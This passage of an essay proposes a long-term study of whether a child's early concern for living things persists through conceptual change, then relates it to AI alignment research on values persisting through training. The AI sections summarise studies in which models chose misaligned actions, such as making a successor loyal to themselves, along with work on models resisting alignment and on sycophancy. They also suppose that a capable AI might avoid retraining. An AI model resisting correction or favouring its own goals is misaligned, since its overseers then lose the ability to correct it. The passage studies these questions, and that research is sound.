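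Each visit reminds the child of her bed and may revive a value that would otherwise have lapsed. To test for this, the researchers could visit a randomly chosen third of the children only at the start and the end. If these children prefer their own beds as much as the others do at the end, the reminders are probably not responsible for the preference.

Parents' reports are a poor record of what children hear at home. *Sources of children's knowledge about death and dying* describes a study in which parents who said they talked openly and helpfully about death had children who understood it better. Another study had parents write replies to recorded questions from a five-year-old actor and found no significant link between their replies and their children's understanding. Its sample of 37 was small, but parents may also not do what they say they do. Recording conversations at home on randomly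 chosen days would be better. The researchers should also list the films children watch, since Menendez and colleagues report that 75 per cent of the top animated children's films contained a death.

Recording what parents say can't separate their influence from everything else that differs between families. *Causal Effects of Parent Number Talk on Preschoolers' Number Knowledge* (Gibson, 2020) addresses this problem with an experiment that randomly assigned some parents and children to activities about numbers and others to different activities. Researchers could similarly ask a random half of the parents to talk more about looking after living things, without mentioning the beds. If this raises children's concern for both beds, outside teaching can produce such concern.

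The study ends with a savings test for children who no longer favour their own bed. The researchers randomly choose the blue or the red bed for each child, read her stories about its living things, and count how many stories she needs before she starts spending more on it. If children need fewer stories for the bed they once looked after, some trace of the early value probably remains.

### What each history predicts

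The table covers the five histories described earlier. "General concern" means the total a child spends on living things across both beds. The predictions are for pure cases in which the child has learned the new concept by the end. An asterisk marks a prediction that at least one other history shares.

| Measurement | Carried trace | Reteaching from outside | Inborn source | Old concept kept | Continuity in hindsight |
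|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General concern at the end | High* | High* | High* | High* | High for some things |
| Visits every two months | No gap* | Gap until someone teaches her | Gap until something upsets her | No gap* | Gradual shift |
| General concern with little teaching at home | High* | Low | High* | High* | High for some things |
| Preference for own bed | Yes* | No* | No* | Yes* | No* |
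| Conflict items she protects | Moss, mainly in own bed | Moss, equally in both beds | Neither moss nor fountain | Fountain, mainly in own bed | No fixed pattern |
| Savings for own bed | Yes* | No* | No* | Yes* | No* |

General concern at the end hardly distinguishes the histories, though it is closest to what an ordinary survey measures. A preference for her own bed would show that something from the early value survived, but not whether it had moved to the new concept. To learn that, the researchers need the results for the moss and the fountain. Studying families in which nobody talks about living things helps to separate reteaching from an inborn source.

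The predictions about gaps are the least reliable, because a child can keep a value despite a gap or relearn it without one. The conflict items look better because each history predicts a different result. But they rely on only two things in each bed, so a child who happens to find moss disgusting would tell the researchers little.

### How many children?

Suppose the true correlation between a child's assigned bed and her later preference is 0.2, so that the assignment explains 4 per cent of the variation. The researchers want 80 per cent power, meaning that they would detect a correlation of this size in four out of five such studies. They test at the 5 per cent level, so they would wrongly report a correlation in one study out of twenty if there were none. The usual method first converts the correlation r to

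z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

which is about 0.2027 for r = 0.2. The required number of children is then

n = (2.80 / z)² + 3 ≈ 194.

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5 per cent significance level, and 0.84, for 80 per cent power. If 30 per cent of the children drop out, the study has to start with 194 / 0.7, or about 277 children. Gao and colleagues lost 14 of their 80 eligible children during a much shorter study, so 30 per cent over three years seems reasonable.

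| True correlation | Children needed at the end | Children needed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 783 | 1,119 |
| 0.2 | 194 | 277 |
| 0.3 | 85 | 121 |

Frequent visits can reduce the number of children needed. If the score from one visit has a reliability of 0.4, the average of six visits has a reliability of about 0.8, assuming independent errors. This would raise an observed correlation of 0.2 to about 0.28, so 96 children remaining at the end would be enough.

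However, 194 children are enough only to find out whether the preference lasts. To find out whether conceptual change weakens it, the researchers have to compare the correlations in the early and late groups. Even if the correlation were 0.2 in one group and zero in the other, they would need about 385 children in each. The real difference would be smaller, because the lessons don't change every child's concept. If 60 per cent of the early group and 30 per cent of the late group had the new concept, the study would need about 8,500 children, even if acquiring the concept destroyed the preference, so improving the lessons would help far more than adding a few schools.

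### What the study could not do

An inborn source is the hardest rival explanation to rule out, because researchers can record what a mother says and choose at random which mothers say more, but they can't record or withhold the distress a child feels when an animal cries. The coin toss rules out an inborn source only for the preference between the beds. If children still protect the moss in their own beds at eight, that would show that a small value can persist through this conceptual change, but their general concern for animals might still develop again from distress. To test that concern in the same way, researchers would have to decide at random which four-year-olds come to care about animals.

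An inborn source could also affect the conflict items. Barrett and Behne (2005) propose that children understand death as the end of agency partly through a mental system that develops early. If a similar system makes people care about whatever moves by itself, a child might protect the fountains in both beds without having kept her old concept of life. Comparing the beds would reveal this. The earlier test with the oak and the wind lacks this comparison, so a woman's hurried concern for the wind is weaker evidence than it seemed that her childhood concept survived.

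A child might also favour the blue bed at eight because she remembers it was hers and thinks she ought to stay loyal to it. At the end, the researchers should ask which bed she looked after. If children who have forgotten still favour the bed they looked after, memory of the assignment is unlikely to be the reason. But there may be few such children, and a child who can't recall the assignment may still have some memory of it.

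Some experiments that would give clearer answers are unethical, such as trying to destroy a child's concern for animals to see whether it returns, forbidding her parents to teach her kindness, hurting an animal in front of her to test whether distress rebuilds the value, or keeping her ignorant of biology for years beyond the normal age. Even the sticker task needs care, because a child mustn't think that a snail died when she ran out of stickers. The researchers could move the snail to another garden and show her that it was safe.

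Learning early about the body is less likely to cause harm. Slaughter and Griffiths (2007), in *Death Understanding and Fear of Death in Young Children*, found that among 90 children aged four to eight, those with a more mature understanding of death were less afraid of it. If understanding reduces the fear, though, the late group would be more afraid while they waited, and a child whose grandfather died during the study should get the lessons at once. Permission would still be hard to get. *Sources of children's knowledge about death and dying* reports that ethics boards, education departments, teachers and parents often refuse such research, and that there are hardly any training studies of children's understanding of death. A team refused permission to ask about death could still use the interviews about life and body parts.

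## What may be concluded about AI in each case?

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its builders intend. Some alignment researchers think the way people acquire their values is among the best evidence they have.

### The argument from existing minds

Alex Turner, who disagreed with Stuart Armstrong about contraception, set out this view in a 2022 essay and credited Quintin Pope with the habit of thought behind it. Theorists had been asking how to design an agent that would fill the universe with diamonds and keep doing so when its theory of physics changed. Turner and Pope reply that some people already care about diamonds. Nobody knows whether the theorists' problem has a neat solution, but there must be a causal explanation of how those people came to care. Turner thinks that if aliens handed over a few billion trained protein computers, some with human values,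 alignment researchers should make studying them their top priority.

On this view, evolution provided a learning process and some crude rewards, and each person's values develop through experience rather than being written directly into their genes. Builders of AI can't rerun evolution, but they might copy the principles of the learning process, just as the Wright brothers built a flying machine without breeding birds.

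Critics answered that many researchers had already considered the human mechanisms and concluded that these wouldn't carry over to AI. People have roughly equal power, for instance, and often care little about much weaker creatures such as animals. Defenders replied that many parents love their children and some people care a great deal about animals, so some mechanism must be able to produce concern for the weak. Another critic suggested that human values look stable only because human intelligence is limited, and that people who could rewrite their own minds would end up with different values.

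Turner and Pope are right that an explanation exists, but AI builders may not be able to use it. Turner wants a step-by-step account of how childhood rewards and experiences produce a value, but admits to having only parts of one. A critic doubted that anyone has explained any part of human psychology that thoroughly. In the girl's case, researchers can't yet tell which of five possible histories is true, and each has a different lesson for AI.

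### Values in a better model of the world

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, doubts that many human values would fit a much deeper understanding of the world. In *Which values are stable under ontology*, Ngo gives the example of someone who disapproves of betting. Every action with an uncertain outcome is a kind of bet, so the category matters less in a sophisticated theory of uncertainty. Ngo thinks human values began as rules of thumb for satisfying inborn drives. Such rules tend to rely on messy concepts, and people find it hard to keep caring about those concepts once they understand them deeply.

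One critic replied that betting is still clearly different from buying groceries. Another argued that real values survive any change of this kind. People didn't stop valuing one another when they learned that they are made of atoms, and a child who comes home to find that his mother hasn't baked the promised cake still values cake. Others objected that God is unlike the cake, because believers think God's existence makes other things good. The critic who gave the cake example also wondered whether surviving such changes might be what defines a value. That would make persistence true by definition and useless for predicting what an AI will do, because any disposition that vanished would not count as a value.

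Ngo's *Value systematization* describes how values could change even in an agent that wants to preserve them. An agent systematises its values when it starts to represent them as special cases of a simpler and broader value, as when someone with many separate worries about nature becomes an environmentalist. Ngo expects agents to trade off simplicity against preserving their existing values (conservatism). What counts as simple depends on the agent's concepts, so a change in those concepts could favour new simplifications. At thirty, the girl might decide that her concern for cats and beetles was really about suffering, and stop caring about the oak. Ngo worries that an AI that values appearing trustworthy might similarly come to value influence over people.

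A commenter objected that an agent caring about three things has no reason to care about a fourth just because it sums them up. The agent could use the fourth as a shortcut in planning and still check its plans against the original three. The commenter added that the human examples mostly come from people doing moral philosophy, which is nothing like training a neural network. Ngo answered that old values are often too vague to keep as they are. Before Darwin, people had a notion of how well organisms fit their surroundings, but it was mixed with theology, and Darwin's theory changed the notion itself.

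Ngo acknowledges that the idea is speculative. But if it is right, a value can persist and still cause trouble, because the early value leaves a trace that helps produce a later value the builders would never have accepted.

### From the girl to a machine

If the girl's concern persisted, then at least one kind of learner can carry a learned value over to new concepts unaided. The commenter who said that people do this easily would have a better example than physics students. To expect the same of an AI, one has to assume that the machine has a counterpart to whatever carried the value over in the child, and that the conceptual changes are of similar size. The girl's new idea of life still covers the cat and the beetles, but a system that became far more intelligent might revise its concepts until little of the old categories remained. Armstrong told AXRP about Nate Soares's idea that capabilities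 will at some point become much easier to generalise than values.

If her mother restored the concern, the case would show only that a value can come back while someone is still there to teach it. For this to help with an AI, its developers must notice the lapse, still hold the value themselves and still be able to change the system. A seven-year-old can do little to stop her mother from teaching her again, but a capable AI might find ways to avoid retraining. A powerful AI might also do much more harm before anyone corrected it than a child does by stamping on beetles for six months.

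Perhaps nothing the girl had learned survived, and her inborn distress at an animal's cry rebuilt the concern. The question is then whether an AI keeps anything comparable after training. A reward signal of the kind de Blanc discusses can do a similar job during training, but it usually stops when training ends, while the girl may feel that distress all her life. The inference therefore requires a source of the value that keeps working and that the system can't easily tamper with. People do tamper with theirs, and a critic of Turner and Pope mentioned drugs that increase empathy and drugs that make soldiers ruthless. The critic thought an AI would find such tampering much easier.

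Coexistence would be a warning that an AI might define a category correctly but still value things by an older one, just as the girl might say that oaks are alive but feel nothing when somebody saws into one. Suppose a hospital's system learns to protect personal data from examples that all contain names, and later learns that data are personal if they can identify someone. It may explain the new definition perfectly, yet freely share a DNA sample without a name and refuse to share a list of invented names. The warning applies only if AI systems, like people, keep old concepts beside new ones. Researchers can test this directly on the system by using the sample and the list as conflict items.

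The last possibility was that observers see the continuity only in hindsight. In that case, children provide no evidence that values survive, but developers should still write down in advance which later choices would count as keeping the value. This advice hardly depends on children and machines being alike, because it guards against a mistake by the observer.

### Copies with different pasts

Researchers can separate some of these histories far better by experimenting on AI than by studying children. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, and it stores what it learns in its weights, the strengths of its connections. Developers first pretrain it on an enormous amount of text, then post-train it, usually on examples of good answers and then on comparisons between better and worse ones.

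Developers can copy a model's weights, give one copy an early value, withhold it from another, and put both through the same later training. Any difference that remains must come from the early training or from chance. Testing is also easier than with children, because answering questions doesn't change a model's weights and so can't revive a fading value.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses such a design with a value close to the girl's. The researchers trained one copy of a model on synthetic documents about animal welfare and another copy on control text, then trained both on the same 200,000 instruction-following examples.

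Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models that differed only in their training text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus about one per cent of synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The researchers asked each model to choose between two actions, such as making its successor loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The table gives the share of misaligned choices each model made before post-training.

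| What the model read about AI | Questions with matching synthetic documents | Questions without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples also worked on questions for which nobody had written documents, so the model hadn't just memorised answers. All the models then went through identical post-training, which included over two million conversations. Afterwards, when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time and the ordinary model 34 per cent. The gap had shrunk from 36 points to 25, so about 70 per cent of it remained, although the added instruction makes this comparison rough.

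The model with bad examples doesn't fit this pattern, because it began slightly worse than the ordinary model but ended better. In the linear model used earlier, a would have to be positive for the good examples and negative for the bad ones, so no single number describes how much of the past carries over. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. Chance may also play a part, since the error bars reflect different wordings of the questions, not repeated training runs.

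The effect of the good examples counts as persistence under the trace condition, because identical post-training couldn't have created the difference. But the post-training taught the models to hold conversations and refuse dangerous requests. It wasn't designed to change what they understood by "AI" or "deception", and the tests measured the models' choices rather than their concepts. The trace also didn't need to be old, since adding good examples only in the last tenth of pretraining produced most of the benefit.

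*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Developers make a reward model by retraining a language model on people's preferences. Christian and colleagues asked questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever, and looked at which words scored highest. Among the top ten words of reward models built on the Gemma family, an average of five concerned relationships ("love") and none concerned personal freedom or success. For those built on the Llama family, an average of 3.67 concerned relationships and 2.33 concerned personal freedom or success.

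The difference appeared even when the same developer had used the same preference data for both families, and Christian and colleagues traced it to the pretrained models. It also lasted when they trained reward models themselves. But Gemma and Llama differ in many ways besides their early values, so the comparison is more like one between immigrants from two countries than one between children assigned by a coin toss. It also concerns behaviour, in this case the scores that the models give to words, and doesn't establish whether preference training changed any concepts.

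### Values that nobody opposes

A value can also last because nothing acts to change it. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four language models through post-training and repeatedly asked them 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. Another model classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. The first stage of post-training, in which the models imitated example answers, set their positions quickly. One set of examples made a Llama model's answers on immigration 38 percentage points more likely to be neutral, and the change was nearly complete within the first tenth of that stage. A different set made supportive answers 15 points more likely and barely changed the likelihood of neutral ones.

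The second stage, which used pairs of better and worse answers, usually changed the positions much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, which seems to understate them, since one method made support on climate change 27 points more likely. They also found that the better and worse answers in the usual datasets rarely take different positions. When they made 9,453 pairs that did, a common method called DPO shifted the probability of supporting immigration by 53 points where the better answers were supportive. The positions had therefore been stable earlier at least partly because the paired answers rarely disagreed.

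Another method, PPO, left the probability unchanged even with the new pairs. PPO penalises a model for departing from a saved earlier version, so this result doesn't show that the value was well anchored. It is as if someone had kept recordings of the girl at five and corrected her whenever she said something different. Bhatia and colleagues measured positions in answers throughout, and there is no sign that the models acquired a new concept of immigration.

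The behavior that persists may also be one developers hoped to replace. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe or cheerful text and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more of the safe or cheerful examples performed better at first, but after a little training on the opposite, their performance fell faster and ended lower. Their higher starting point might explain the faster fall but not the lower end point. Ji and colleagues conclude that models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining. This tendency was stronger in larger models and after more pretraining.

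In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on the answers of either an earlier or a later saved version. Training towards the earlier version produced a smaller training error in all 27 comparisons, though in one the difference was tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). Both experiments resemble savings, since old behaviour seems to return with little teaching, but neither included a comparison model that had never learned that behaviour. Ji and colleagues measured errors and the quality of answers, and a few thousand examples of this kind probably changed the models' behaviour far more than their concepts.

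*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 that both found that behaviour learned in pretraining is harder to remove than behaviour learned later. Sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's opinion, seems to develop differently. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) compared 29 models before and after post-training. Sycophancy rose in some and fell in others, with a median change of 0.11. But the pattern of questions on which a model gave in was almost entirely new. Before post-training, the pattern's median similarity to the final one was 0.03, on a scale where the final model scores 1. Anyone who measured only the amount of sycophancy could mistake a newly learned pattern for a surviving one. This study, too, tracked the models' answers, not their concepts.

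### Hidden traces and new concepts

Some traces don't appear in a model's answers. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger gave language models a test like the one in which people relearned part of a keyboard. They retrained models on some of the facts that an earlier procedure was supposed to have removed, then tested them on the others. The models recovered much of the knowledge left out of the retraining, so the earlier procedure had mostly hidden that knowledge rather than removed it. The test concerned facts, not values, and the retraining restored access to old knowledge without introducing new concepts.

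*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that two models with equal test scores can need different amounts of further training, depending on how researchers assigned rewards in earlier training. The earlier training had changed the weights in a way that the models' answers may not reveal, and a model with better scores could even learn more slowly. This general trace affects how fast a model learns, but the experiment doesn't show that any particular value or concept survived. A savings test for a value would have to subtract this effect, just as the lessons about old buildings make it possible to subtract a child's general ability to learn.

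None of these experiments was designed to change the concepts on which a value depends. Researchers can look for such a change inside a model. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) compared models' internal activity before and after further training on computer code. Activity in the last layer changed less in models that had already received suitable intermediate training. But a model's activity can change without any change in its concepts, and the study did not examine values.

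A direct test could use an invented category. Researchers would teach a model that "glims" are things that move by themselves, then make two copies and train only one to protect glims. Both copies would then read the same texts, which explain that a glim is really anything with a working body and never mention protection. Once both copies used the new definition reliably, the researchers would test them on two conflict items: a drifting stone, which is a glim only by the old definition, and a rooted plant, which is a glim only by the new one. The table shows some possible results.

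| Copy and outcome | Protects the stone | Protects the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Never learned to protect glims | 10% | 30% |
| Learned to, and the value moved to the new concept | 10% | 80% |
| Learned to, and the value stayed with the old concept | 70% | 30% |
| Learned to, and the value disappeared | 10% | 30% |

Researchers can't obtain the first row for the girl. It shows how often the model would protect the plant without the early value, because of everything else it has learned. In this example, when the value moves to the new concept, the second copy protects the plant 50 percentage points more often than the first, and only the early training can account for the difference. Researchers could repeat the experiment with larger revisions of the concept to find out where the value stops carrying over.
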